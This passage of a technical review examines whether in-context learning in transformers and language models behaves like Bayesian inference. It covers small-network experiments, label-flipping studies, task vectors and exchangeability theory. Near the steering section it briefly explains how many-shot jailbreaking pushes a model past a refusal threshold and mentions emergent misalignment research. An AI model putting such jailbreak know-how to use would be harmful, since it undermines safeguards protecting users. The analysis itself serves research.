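$$N^*=\left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

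With more tasks, the numerator grows, and ΔL shrinks because the two predictors become more alike. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the time before the switch would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and they found this in their networks.

The researchers tested the formula on regression, on a classification problem, and on predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn. It closely predicted the networks' outputs across 72 combinations of problem and network design, each with 11 training runs. In regression it explained 97% of the variance on average, which is impressive for three fitted numbers. But the complexity measure is crude, because the size of compressed code is only a stand-in for how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. In three of the classification conditions, the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's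 code by five to get a good fit.

The formula also implies that the threshold depends on the length of training, and on this point Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the earlier result. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, networks only came closer to ridge regression as training went on. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance to both predictors and found that with 256 or 512 tasks, their networks approached both, but approached the memorising predictor faster. The two observations are compatible. The groups disagree about what would happen after much longer training than either ran, and the formula's prediction for that is an extrapolation.

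For Wurgaft and colleagues, whether the switch counts as Bayesian depends on the assumptions. If the prior includes a preference for simple predictors, choosing the generalising one early in training can be close to optimal even though its training loss is higher. This claim is about how training selects a predictor, and it uses a prior partly fitted to the networks' behaviour. It is weaker than showing that a network has the posterior implied by a prior fixed in advance.

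### Whether attention carries out exact updates

A prediction that is right on average can still have the wrong uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the transformers' uncertainty with the correct uncertainty, measuring both as entropy in bits (a fair coin flip has one bit). Their controlled test problems, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels, each have a known exact posterior and far too many possible tasks for a network to memorise.

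In one problem, the task is a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, and the prompt reveals the pairs one at a time. After 12 pairs, 8 outputs remain unused, so the Bayesian prediction gives each a probability of 1/8, for an entropy of 3 bits. Over 2,000 new matchings, the predictions of a transformer with 2.67 million weights differed from the Bayesian entropy by an average of 0.003 bits. Distributions with equal entropy can still differ, but the transformer's were also close to the Bayesian ones, with an average KL divergence below 0.001.

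Another problem uses five-state hidden Markov models. A new hidden Markov model generates each sequence, and the start of the prompt gives its transition and emission probabilities. The network has to track how probable each hidden state is as the symbols arrive. Its average entropy error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. Because the prompt includes the probabilities, this problem tests how well a network tracks a hidden state when the task is given, not whether it can infer the task from examples.

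Agarwal and colleagues examined what attention contributes inside the networks. In the matching problem, the first layer gives different inputs nearly perpendicular internal labels, which later layers can use to look them up. Removing one head from that layer did far more damage than removing any other. Deeper layers attend mostly to the possibilities that remain. The attention patterns settled early in training, while the predictions kept improving. Most of the numerical updating seems to happen in the feedforward layers, which process each position separately, so attention mainly moves relevant information to the positions that need it.

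This routing matters more on long sequences. A network trained with attention switched off in its top two layers had an error on hidden Markov models of only 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols, but 1.79 bits at 50.

Some of these updates do not require attention, however. The next table compares transformers with LSTMs, purely feedforward networks, and Mamba, which carries a running state forward and uses each new input to determine what to keep. In the recall test, a model receives pairs of symbols and must later supply the partner of one of them. The transformer in the hidden Markov column is a different model from the more accurate one above.

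| Network | Matching, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov model, entropy error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The LSTM failed on hidden Markov models even though LSTMs outperformed transformers on GINC. GINC used the same five concepts throughout, so a network could store them in its weights. In the hidden Markov model task, the probabilities change with every sequence, so the network has to infer them from the prompt.

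### Where the exactness breaks down

The matching problem has only one kind of task. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) added a second. Half of the sequences used an arbitrary one-to-one matching of the numbers 0 to 15, and the other half used a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps round after 15. A single input-output pair fits both equally well. If a second pair fits the same rotation as the first, the odds become 15 to 1 in favour of a rotation, because an arbitrary matching could have produced any of the 15 remaining outputs. A third pair that fits raises the odds to 15 × 14, or 210, to 1.

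A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this well, with an entropy error of 0.12 bits, and one with 25 million weights reduced the error to 0.008. Dalal and colleagues then replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, changed their meanings in every sequence, and gave the key at the start of the prompt. The evidence was the same, so a Bayesian would assign the same probabilities. But the networks failed on this version, with an error of 1.28 bits for the small network and still 1.17 bits for one with 316 million weights. They learned to rule out outputs that had already been used, but they never learned to detect rotations.

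Further tests traced the difficulty to combining two steps, decoding a symbol and then adding to it. A network trained only to decode the key reached 100% accuracy, but one trained to do both steps reached 18.6%. Arbitrary symbols caused no trouble when their meanings were fixed (0.009 bits). Even when the meanings changed, small networks were nearly exact if the special kind of task used swapped pairs instead of arithmetic, so that if A leads to B, then B leads to A.

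Even with ordinary numbers, networks failed to recognise slightly harder functions of the form *ax + b*, calculated with wraparound, and making the networks nine times larger did not help. Dalal and colleagues did not try every training method that had helped with rotations, so these functions may still be learnable. In all of these problems, the Bayesian prediction minimises the training loss, but whether training got near it depended on the calculation required. A network can follow Bayes' rule closely for the hypotheses it can recognise and behave as if the others did not exist.

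### Recovering the posterior behind the predictions

Different posteriors can produce the same next prediction. For example, a fair coin and a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails both give a 50% chance of heads on the next flip. Aswadi and colleagues address this with predictive Monte Carlo, which requires only that the network can generate data. The method is closely related to the martingale posterior.

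For a coin, the method works like this:

1. Give the network a prompt of observed flips.
2. Draw the next flip from the network's prediction, add it to the sequence, and repeat several hundred times.
3. Calculate the share of heads in the completed sequence. This is one draw from the network's implied posterior over the coin's bias.
4. Return to the original prompt and repeat many times to build up the whole distribution.

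An empty prompt gives the implied prior. The shares of heads would cluster around one half for the fair coin, while each share would be close to 0 or 1 for the other coin, so the method distinguishes two posteriors that give the same next prediction.

Aswadi and colleagues trained a small transformer on flips of coins with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, then gave it 32 flips, 5 of them heads. The exact posterior over the coin's bias has a mean of 6/34, or about 0.18. The transformer then generated 1,000 continuations of 450 flips each, and the distribution of the bias estimated from them closely matched the exact posterior.

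The method relies on being able to estimate the coin's bias from a long enough sequence. This is possible if the sequence is exchangeable, meaning that its joint probability is the same in every order. When each item depends on the one before, a weaker condition called Markov exchangeability is used instead. It requires that a sequence's probability depend only on its first item and on how often each transition between items occurs, including from an item to itself. AABAB and ABAAB, for example, both start with A and contain one step from A to A, two from A to B and one from B to A, so they must have the same probability. If every item also keeps recurring, the latent task is a table of transition probabilities, which can be estimated from the transition counts in a long sequence.

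Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to urns with 12 colours, regression with 8 weights and Markov chains with 10 states. In regression, they had the network predict probabilities for 256 bins so it could generate targets as well as estimate their mean. For networks trained on a few tasks, the recovered prior matched the training tasks, and the recovered posterior matched the memorising one on prompts from those tasks. With more tasks, the posterior moved towards the generalising one. Transient generalisation also appeared in all three problems. For urns, the task-diversity threshold was visible in the recovered posteriors but not in the predictions at the prompt length tested, which suggests the method can detect things that comparing predictions misses.

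On prompts from new regression tasks, the posterior recovered from a network trained on eight tasks matched neither reference posterior. The network may have had a third posterior, or its generated sequences may have been too far from exchangeable for the recovered distribution to be a posterior. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell which, because there is no computationally practical test of the required conditions for trained networks. They also trained only one network for each number of tasks, so the experiments do not show how much the results vary between training runs.

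### From artificial sequences to natural text

These experiments show that ordinary training on next-item prediction can produce a transformer whose uncertainty is almost exactly Bayesian on tasks it has never seen, which refutes any argument that transformers cannot do this in principle.

The results from small transformers are much weaker evidence about what a language model does with a natural prompt. The small networks' test prompts have the same format as their training sequences, whereas a few-shot prompt looks unlike most training documents. Also, no one can write down the memorising and generalising predictors for a text corpus.

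Dalal and colleagues tested some older language models on the swapping problem, with up to seven revealed pairs. The models became more certain as evidence accumulated, as they should, but their entropy errors were large: 0.60 bits for GPT-4o and 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.011 for the specially trained network. The researchers warn that these errors are not directly comparable, partly because they had to estimate the language models' predictions from a few reported probabilities or from 20 samples.

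The comparison is also hard to interpret because the prompt told the language models that the function was one-to-one, but not that half of the functions consisted of swaps. The small network had learned this from its training data. A Bayesian model that took the prompt literally and treated all one-to-one functions as equally likely would give functions consisting of swaps a total prior probability of about one in ten million. It would score badly even though it updated correctly. Comparing a language model's predictions with a single reference therefore cannot distinguish a wrong prior from a wrong update unless the model's prior is known.

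The small networks also work without writing out intermediate steps, whereas current language models can write them out. Filbry and colleagues found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update directly in context, but do far better when they can reason and run code. The limits on what a small transformer can calculate in one pass therefore don't apply to what an assistant can work out.

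Small networks may be most useful for studying a mechanism in isolation. Aswadi and colleagues suggest training one on a mixture of behavioural personas, then using predictive Monte Carlo to track its posterior over personas before, during and after exposure to adversarial examples. This would be a controlled version of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a language model misbehave more broadly. They do not know whether the method would work directly on language models.

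In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, networks trained on fewer than the threshold number of tasks got worse at new tasks when given more data from the same ones. They therefore recommend looking for ways to make the tasks in language data more diverse, but they note that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks. Without a way to count the tasks, we can't tell whether a language model is above or below such a threshold.

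## Whether large models recognise a known task or learn a new one

Because nobody can list all the tasks in a large model's training data, researchers can instead test whether it recognises a known task or learns a new one by changing the labels in its prompt. Suppose the prompt contains film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", with some labels wrong. If the model only uses the prompt to select a task it learned in training, the wrong labels should have little effect on its predictions, because the reviews and the two label words already indicate sentiment classification. The effect should be large if the model learns from the examples how reviews and labels go together.

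Bayes' rule allows either outcome, depending on which tasks have prior probability. A Bayesian might give ordinary labelling a prior of 0.90, reversed labelling 0.05 and labelling by coin flip 0.05, with the usual 1% error rate in the first two. A single reversed label is 99 times more probable under reversed labelling than under ordinary labelling, so it shifts the odds from 18 to 1 in favour of ordinary labelling to 5.5 to 1 in favour of reversed labelling. If reversed labelling had a prior of zero, no number of reversed labels would make the Bayesian adopt it.

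If 8 of 16 labels are wrong, coin flipping explains them far better than ordinary or reversed labelling does. The Bayesian then gives the right label for the next review a probability barely above 0.5, compared with 0.99 after 16 correct labels. But the right label still ranks first, because ordinary labelling had a higher prior probability than reversed labelling. Accuracy therefore would not change, even though the Bayesian had inferred that the labels were random.

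### The random-label and flipped-label experiments

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights. Replacing the labels of 16 examples with random ones typically lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. Models still did better with examples whose labels were all wrong than with no examples, although the wrong labels lowered GPT-J's classification performance by nearly 10 points.

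Other changes to the prompt reduced performance more. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from another corpus lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly. This pattern is consistent with the model recognising a known task, since the inputs and label words identify the task even when the pairings are wrong.

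Reversing the labels is a harder test, because the examples then support a consistent rule that contradicts the ordinary meaning of the words. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) used 16 examples per class and scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models hardly changed their answers. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions never scored much below chance. Instruction tuning also made the models better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". It seems to have strengthened learning from examples, but strengthened reliance on the words' meanings more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary labels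 restored the ability to follow reversed ones.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure task recognition and task learning separately. A model recognises a task when it identifies the task from examples, even without correct labels, and applies what it already knows about it. It learns a task when it picks up a link between inputs and labels that was absent from training. In their experiments, recognition did not improve with larger models or more examples, but learning did.

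Later, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that task recognition and task learning compete during training, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the two abilities to different attention heads. The recognition heads attend more to the example labels, and the learning heads attend more to the new input.

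### Why labels matter more than accuracy suggests

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) repeated the random-label experiment and also measured the log-probability of the right label. It tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of examples from zero to the most the prompt could hold. When a model could do a task at all, random labels almost always lowered the log-probability. For LLaMA-2-70B, the drop ranged from 0.04 to 0.80 across the nine tasks. On one sentiment task, random labels made all the Falcon models' predictions less certain, but only one model lost much accuracy, which is similar to how the imaginary Bayesian behaved.

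Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from randomising the labels. The earlier study did not measure probabilities, mostly used 16 examples, and included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. On some tasks, its models may also have been close to guessing even with correct labels.

To test whether models can learn a task they could not have memorised, Kossen and colleagues showed them private messages between two of the researchers and asked who had written each one. Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct did better than chance. The training data surely contained other cases of telling authors apart, but not these two people's writing styles. A Bayesian could solve this task with a broad prior over writing styles, just as ridge regression finds weights that never appeared in training. Success on a new task is therefore compatible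 with the Bayesian theory, though it is evidence against a version in which the prior covers only a fixed list of memorised tasks.

Two other findings are harder for the theory to explain. With reversed labels, the models followed the examples more often than chance, but their confidence levelled off well below what it reached with ordinary labels. They learned the labels "A" and "B" equally easily whichever way they were assigned, so the difficulty came from the meanings of the ordinary labels. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples cannot overcome preferences from training. If that were true for any number of examples, it would be hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule, because enough consistent evidence outweighs any prior that gives the correct task a probability above zero. But the prompts had already reached the models' maximum length, so the experiment could not show what more examples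 would do.

Kossen and colleagues also found that models favour whichever labelling rule appears nearer the end of the prompt. They gave models equal numbers of ordinary and reversed labels, with the ordinary labels first, the reversed labels first, or the two alternating. A Bayesian who assumed that one fixed task produced independent examples would ignore their order, but one who expected the task to change partway through would also favour recent examples. The result may therefore reflect a different assumption about the data rather than a faulty update. Kossen and colleagues warn that later user input could easily override a prompt meant to align a model.

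### What later models do

Model size still matters in newer models. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave Qwen3 models twelve examples with labels such as "animal" and "food", then swapped the two labels. With both the ordinary and the swapped labels, they measured the log-probability of the label that fitted the examples minus that of the other label. Half the sum of the two results measures the influence of the examples, and half the difference measures the influence of the words' meanings.

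| Qwen3 base model | Pull of the examples | Pull of word meaning | Result with exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

Both pulls grew with model size, but the pull of the examples grew faster. In the largest model, the swapped label was on average about 2.9 times as probable as the ordinary one. Post-training multiplied both pulls in the 4-billion-parameter model by about 2.5. In the table, the two pulls add together like evidence and a prior in Bayes' rule because of how Gao and Gao defined them. Any two measurements can be split this way, so the addition does not show that the models follow Bayes' rule.

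Much larger models also follow wrong labels, at least where they have weaker expectations. In *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction*, Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone (2026) gave models between 120 and 328 labelled peptides (short chains of amino acids), then repeated the test with every label wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Gemma-4 31B did worse with wrong labels than with no examples on all five tasks. With wrong labels, no model scored above 0.284 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Guessing would score roughly 0.5 on the two-class tasks, so the models must have been following the wrong labels. Few people have strong intuitions about which peptides assemble themselves, and a language model probably has weaker expectations about that than about what the word "positive" means.

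Examples can also overcome stronger expectations. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), models had to count things in images that contradicted their knowledge of the world. Without examples, they gave many correct answers a probability near zero, but sixteen examples improved this substantially.

Results from smaller models depend heavily on the number of examples. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed reversed sentiment labels about half the time after eight reversed examples, and concluded that small models cannot override the meanings of labels. But in a later experiment on a different sentiment task, the same model learned reversed labels when it had many more examples.

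*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) challenges the Bayesian theory more directly. When all eight examples carried the same label, such as "cat", six small base models labelled dog descriptions correctly at most 12% of the time. When the labels were drawn from five nonsense words, the four models tested put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian would treat varied nonsense as uninformative and fall back on the sensible answer. That seems wrong, because a Bayesian who has seen eight nonsense labels in a row should expect another.

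Liu acknowledges that identical labels are evidence for a task whose answer never changes. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight, and Liu suggests that the posterior crossed a threshold instead of updating smoothly. However, the eighth "cat" label also removes the only counterexample to "always answer cat", so exact Bayesian updating could also produce a large drop at that point.

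### Task vectors and function vectors

If a model infers a task from its examples, researchers may be able to find the inferred task in the model's activations and move it to another prompt. Suppose the model is given "Japan: Tokyo" and "Turkey: Ankara", followed by another country. An experimenter copies the activation just before the model answers, then inserts it at the same point in a prompt containing only "Peru:". If the model now answers "Lima", the copied activation encoded the task.

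Hendel and colleagues called such an activation a task vector. Todd and colleagues built a similar object, the function vector, from the outputs of attention heads. Gao and Gao describe both studies as showing that a few heads carry a compact description of the task to the new input. The survey by Zhou and colleagues lists antonyms among the tasks in the function-vector study, which used Llama 2 and GPT models.

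This is good evidence that the model forms a compact estimate of the task. The activation summarises the examples in a form that works on a new input. Inserting it changes the model's behaviour, an effect that decoding the task from the activation would not show. A latent task plays the same role in the theory, because once it is known, the examples provide no further information.

But a vector that encoded only the most probable task would pass the same test. If an activation acted as a posterior, copying it from the ambiguous Tokyo and Paris prompt would make the model answer "Australia:" with Canberra at 0.79 and Sydney at 0.21, and copying it after Istanbul would make Sydney the more probable answer. Yan and colleagues came closer to such a test in small networks, but natural prompts have no exact posterior to compare with. The same problem affects attempts to decode a user's preferences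 from a model's activations.

### Examples and steering in one formula

Another approach is to predict how a model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for the effects of both in-context examples and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. They applied the formula to personas such as narcissism. To build each persona's steering vector, they averaged the model's activations on answers that fit the persona and subtracted the average for answers that did not.

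The formula starts from the logarithm of Bayes' rule, which turns multiplication into addition. Let *c* be the persona, *c′* its absence, *N* the number of examples and *m* the strength of steering. Then

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\underbrace{b+a\,m}_{\text{log prior odds}}+\underbrace{\gamma N^{1-\alpha}}_{\text{evidence from examples}}$$

Here *b* is the log prior odds without steering, *a* measures how strongly steering shifts them, and γ and α determine how much the examples count. The model's probability of giving the persona's answer equals its posterior for the persona, which is a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of the log odds:

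$$p(\text{persona's answer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\log\text{ odds}}}$$

Independent examples of equal strength would add equal amounts of evidence, which corresponds to α = 0. The researchers allow a larger α because earlier studies found that each further example has less effect, a discount that does not follow from Bayes' rule.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more probable than not:

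$$N^*=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

To see how examples and steering interact, take some made-up values: *b* = −6, γ = 1.5, α = 0.5, and steering that adds 3 to the log odds. The crossover moves from 16 examples to 4. The probability of the persona's answer changes like this:

| Examples | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
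| 16 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 36 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

Steering always adds 3 to the log odds, but it changes behaviour much more with nine examples than with zero or 36. If the model is near the crossover, a small change in the prompt or the steering can therefore change its behaviour suddenly. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model copies them. A model that still refuses after ten examples may comply after a few more.

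The experiments used yes-or-no questions about five personas, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. For each persona and model, the researchers fitted the four numbers *a*, *b*, γ and α to 725 average probabilities, covering 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths. They then predicted results for steering strengths left out of the fit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed values averaged 0.98 for the probabilities and was 0.97 for the crossover points. Qwen, Gemma and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama gave similar results for the probabilities.

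The formula also worked for reversed sentiment labels, with a correlation of 0.96, although Llama-3.1-8B needed many more examples than for the personas. This result counts against a fixed limit on overriding label meanings. For personas that the model already favoured, the correlation dropped to 0.87. The pattern disappeared under very strong steering, which pushed answers towards 50%.

These results are impressive for four fitted numbers, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out steering strengths mostly lay between ones used in the fit, and the researchers did not hold out any prompt lengths. A high correlation is also easier to reach when most probabilities lie near 0 or 1, as they do on either side of a sudden shift.

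### Sharp switches and smooth averages

Bigelow and colleagues took similar sudden shifts in their coin-flip study as a sign of selection instead of averaging. In one test, the models continued a repeating three-flip pattern. Only 3 of the 64 possible six-flip continuations fitted the pattern, and the total probability the models assigned to those three rose abruptly as the prompt grew longer.

But averaging can also produce sharp shifts, as in the capital-city example and the belief-dynamics formula. The formula sets the probability of an answer equal to the posterior for a concept. Averaging over two concepts gives the same result when each concept fully determines the answer.

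The later study cannot settle the question either, because the researchers fitted the formula to averages over 100 prompts at each length. The average could be a smooth sigmoid even if the model switched abruptly on every prompt, provided the switches came at slightly different lengths. The researchers acknowledge that the formula fits averages better than raw data, and compare this with research on people, whose individual judgements may be suboptimal while their average is close to optimal. To distinguish a gradual change from an abrupt switch, one would have to follow a single prompt as it grows and see whether the model gives intermediate probabilities.

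### Whether a Bayesian formula shows Bayesian computation

A good fit by this formula is weak evidence that a model computes a posterior. Without its Bayesian labels, the formula is an ordinary logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a sigmoid. Transformers also add up contributions from many components before turning the total into probabilities. Any mechanism in which each example moves the total slightly towards one answer could produce the same curve. The fit would be stronger evidence if the prior and the weight of each example were measured separately, instead of being estimated from the behaviour the formula has to explain.

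Gao and Gao found a mechanism of this kind in base models with three to four billion weights. It handles sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones:

1. At each label in the prompt, attention heads store the class of the sentence before it, alongside the label itself.
2. When a new sentence arrives, the model works out its class.
3. Other heads compare this class with the stored ones and copy the labels that match.

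The model looks up an answer here and does nothing that resembles weighing alternative tasks. Gao and Gao tested the steps by swapping activations between nearly identical prompts. Changing the class of one example's sentence affected the answer through the stored classes, while exchanging the labels affected it through the stored labels.

A lookup can still agree with Bayes' rule if additional matching examples raise a label's probability by the right amount, even though no part of the network represents a posterior over tasks. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues mainly make a claim about behaviour and leave open how a model carries out the inference, so Gao and Gao's mechanism is compatible with their claim. But the mechanism shows that the shape of a learning curve cannot establish that a model stores a posterior.

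The mechanism also suggests that these models can learn new labels from a prompt but not new distinctions. They could attach a new label to a class they already represented, such as pleasant events. But when the class depended on the third letter of a word or on whether a number was odd, and a simple linear test could not read it from the model's activations, more examples did not help. When Gao and Gao inserted the missing class information by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. These were small models answering without written reasoning, so larger ones may do better.

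## The conditions a Bayesian predictor must meet

A simple lookup can produce a learning curve that looks Bayesian, but we can also test a predictor by checking relations among its own probabilities. These relations must hold if its predictions are averages over a latent task, whatever its prior and method of calculation. A predictor that violates them therefore differs from every Bayesian predictor of a given kind, so the test doesn't require guessing the prior.

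### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if its joint probability is the same in every order. Suppose a Bayesian predicts the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, starting with a uniform prior, which treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally probable. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With 3 heads in 4 tosses, that is 4/6, or 2/3. The probability that the next two tosses are heads then tails is 2/3 × 2/7 = 4/21. The probability of tails then heads is 1/3 × 4/7, which is also 4/21.

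Exchangeability describes what someone knows about a sequence, not necessarily how the sequence arises. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, illustrate this with repeated draws from an urn whose mix of colours is unknown. If each ball is returned to the urn, no draw physically affects another, but the draws are still dependent for the person predicting them because each one reveals something about the mix.

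The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that an infinite exchangeable sequence always has the form of a Bayesian model:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i\mid\theta)\;\pi(d\theta)$$

Here the items are independent given the latent variable θ, and π is a prior over θ. For the coin, θ is the long-run share of heads. This share converges in every exchangeable sequence, but its limit varies between sequences, and π is the distribution of these limits.

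The theorem explains why an exchangeable predictor acts as if it had a prior. The predictor's probability for the next item is the joint probability of the sequence with that item divided by the joint probability of the sequence without it. If we write both as integrals over θ, the ratio becomes the posterior predictive distribution, in which Bayes' rule gives the weight on each value of θ. An exchangeable program with no stored prior and no variable for the coin's bias would therefore make exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian who had both.

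De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever and remain exchangeable. If one red and one black card are shuffled and dealt, red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable. But two cards of the same colour are impossible, whereas any mixture of independent, identically distributed draws would give them some probability. Tests on a model with a limited context cover only finite sequences, so they can check only part of what the theorem requires.

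Exchangeability also does not determine the prior. A predictor that was already nearly sure the coin was fair, with a prior equivalent to having seen 50 heads and 50 tails, would give the next head a probability of 53/104, or about 0.51. Both this predictor and the one that gives 2/3 are exchangeable.

### The martingale property

The martingale property requires that a predictor's expected future prediction, averaged over its own simulated data, equal its present prediction. If $P_n(y)$ is the probability that the next item is *y* after *n* items, then

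$$\mathbb{E}\left[P_{n+1}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_n\right]=P_n(y)$$

With the uniform prior, the prediction of 2/3 becomes 5/7 after a head and 4/7 after a tail. The predictor gives heads and tails probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so the average of the new predictions is 10/21 + 4/21 = 2/3. Every toss changes the prediction, but the expected change is zero, because any expected rise or fall should already be included in the current prediction.

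Exchangeability implies the martingale property because swapping the next item with the one after it leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so both items have the same distribution given the past. We forecast the later item by averaging over the possible values of the earlier one, and this average is the left side of the equation. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004), in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*, call a sequence with this property conditionally identically distributed.

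A related rule, which does not require exchangeability, is that the current probability of a fixed latent task must equal its expected probability after the next observation. In the capital-city example, "name the capital" has a probability of 0.8 after Japan and France. If Turkey comes next, the Bayesian predictor gives Ankara a probability of 0.794 and Istanbul 0.206. Ankara would raise the probability of "name the capital" to 0.997 and Istanbul would lower it to 0.039, and the average of these, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.8. This rule matters for conversations because the user's goal may stay the same throughout, even though the messages are rarely exchangeable.

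### A sharpened coin

Now suppose that a program squares its probabilities for heads and tails and rescales them to sum to 1. Sampling from a language model at a temperature of 0.5 does the same thing to its token probabilities. (Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens.)

| Tosses so far | Bayesian, uniform prior | Same predictor, sharpened |
|---|---|---|
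| 3 heads in 4 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Then a head | 0.714 | 0.862 |
| Then a tail | 0.571 | 0.640 |
| Average after one more toss, under its own forecast | 0.667 | 0.818 |

The sharpened prediction drifts from 0.800 to 0.818, although the program has seen no new data. The drift continues if the program keeps tossing. Squaring magnifies any lead, so every simulated sequence eventually becomes an endless run of one face. That face is heads in about 94% of sequences, so the average prediction climbs from 0.80 towards 0.94. Testing a language model at a temperature other than 1 could therefore show a violation even if the model is a perfect Bayesian.

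The sharpened predictor uses only the numbers of heads and tails, so it ignores the order of past tosses. Its sequences are still not exchangeable, because heads then tails has probability 0.800 × 0.138 = 0.110, while tails then heads has probability 0.200 × 0.640 = 0.128. Fortini and Petrone give a theorem stating that a predictor is exchangeable if and only if it ignores the order of past items and, after any past, gives the next two items the same joint probability in either order. The sharpened predictor meets the first condition but not the second.

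### Predictors that do not drift but are not exchangeable

The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability, as Berti and colleagues show with a modified urn. The urn starts with one white and one red ball. The first ball drawn is returned with one more of its colour, and the second with two more. If the first ball is white, the probability of white becomes 2/3. After the second draw it is either 4/5 or 2/5, with an expected value of 2/3, as the martingale property requires. But the draws are not exchangeable, since white-white-red has probability 1/15 and red-white-white has probability 1/10. The order matters because the second draw adds more balls than the first and so has more effect on later probabilities.

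A predictor that gives extra weight to recent examples can therefore pass a martingale test. This matters for language models because Kossen and colleagues found that they favour whichever labelling rule appears nearer the end of the prompt. A second construction from Berti and colleagues implies that a program would pass even if it simulated ten tosses properly and then repeated the tenth forever. Establishing exchangeability would require showing that the martingale property holds for every reordering of the sequence.

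The martingale property guarantees exchangeability only in the limit. The predictions and the observed frequencies converge to the same value, and later parts of the sequence behave more and more like independent draws governed by that value. Like exchangeability, the property does not determine the prior. The coin's predictions would show no drift whether they started at 2/3 or 0.51.

### Uncertainty as missing data

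A predictor without drift also has a well-defined uncertainty about the latent variable. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, argue that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations. Anyone who had seen every past and future toss of a coin would know its bias. One can therefore simulate the missing tosses many times, much as Aswadi and colleagues did with small transformers. The distribution of the long-run share of heads across these simulations is the martingale posterior.

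The martingale property ensures that the predictions in each simulated sequence settle to a limit and that these limits average to the present prediction. If the predictor is an exact Bayesian, a theorem by Joseph Doob implies that the method gives the ordinary posterior. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with 10 observations from a normal distribution whose mean is unknown. The exact posterior had a mean of 1.84 and a variance of 1/11. When they simulated 1,000 more observations in each run, the final estimates of the mean had almost the same distribution. The method is attractive for language models because it also works for predictors that were not derived from a prior and likelihood.

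After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the uniform-prior predictor's long-run shares of heads have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. The sharpened predictor's shares are all 0 or 1, as if the coin had two heads or two tails, even though the observed tosses include both faces.

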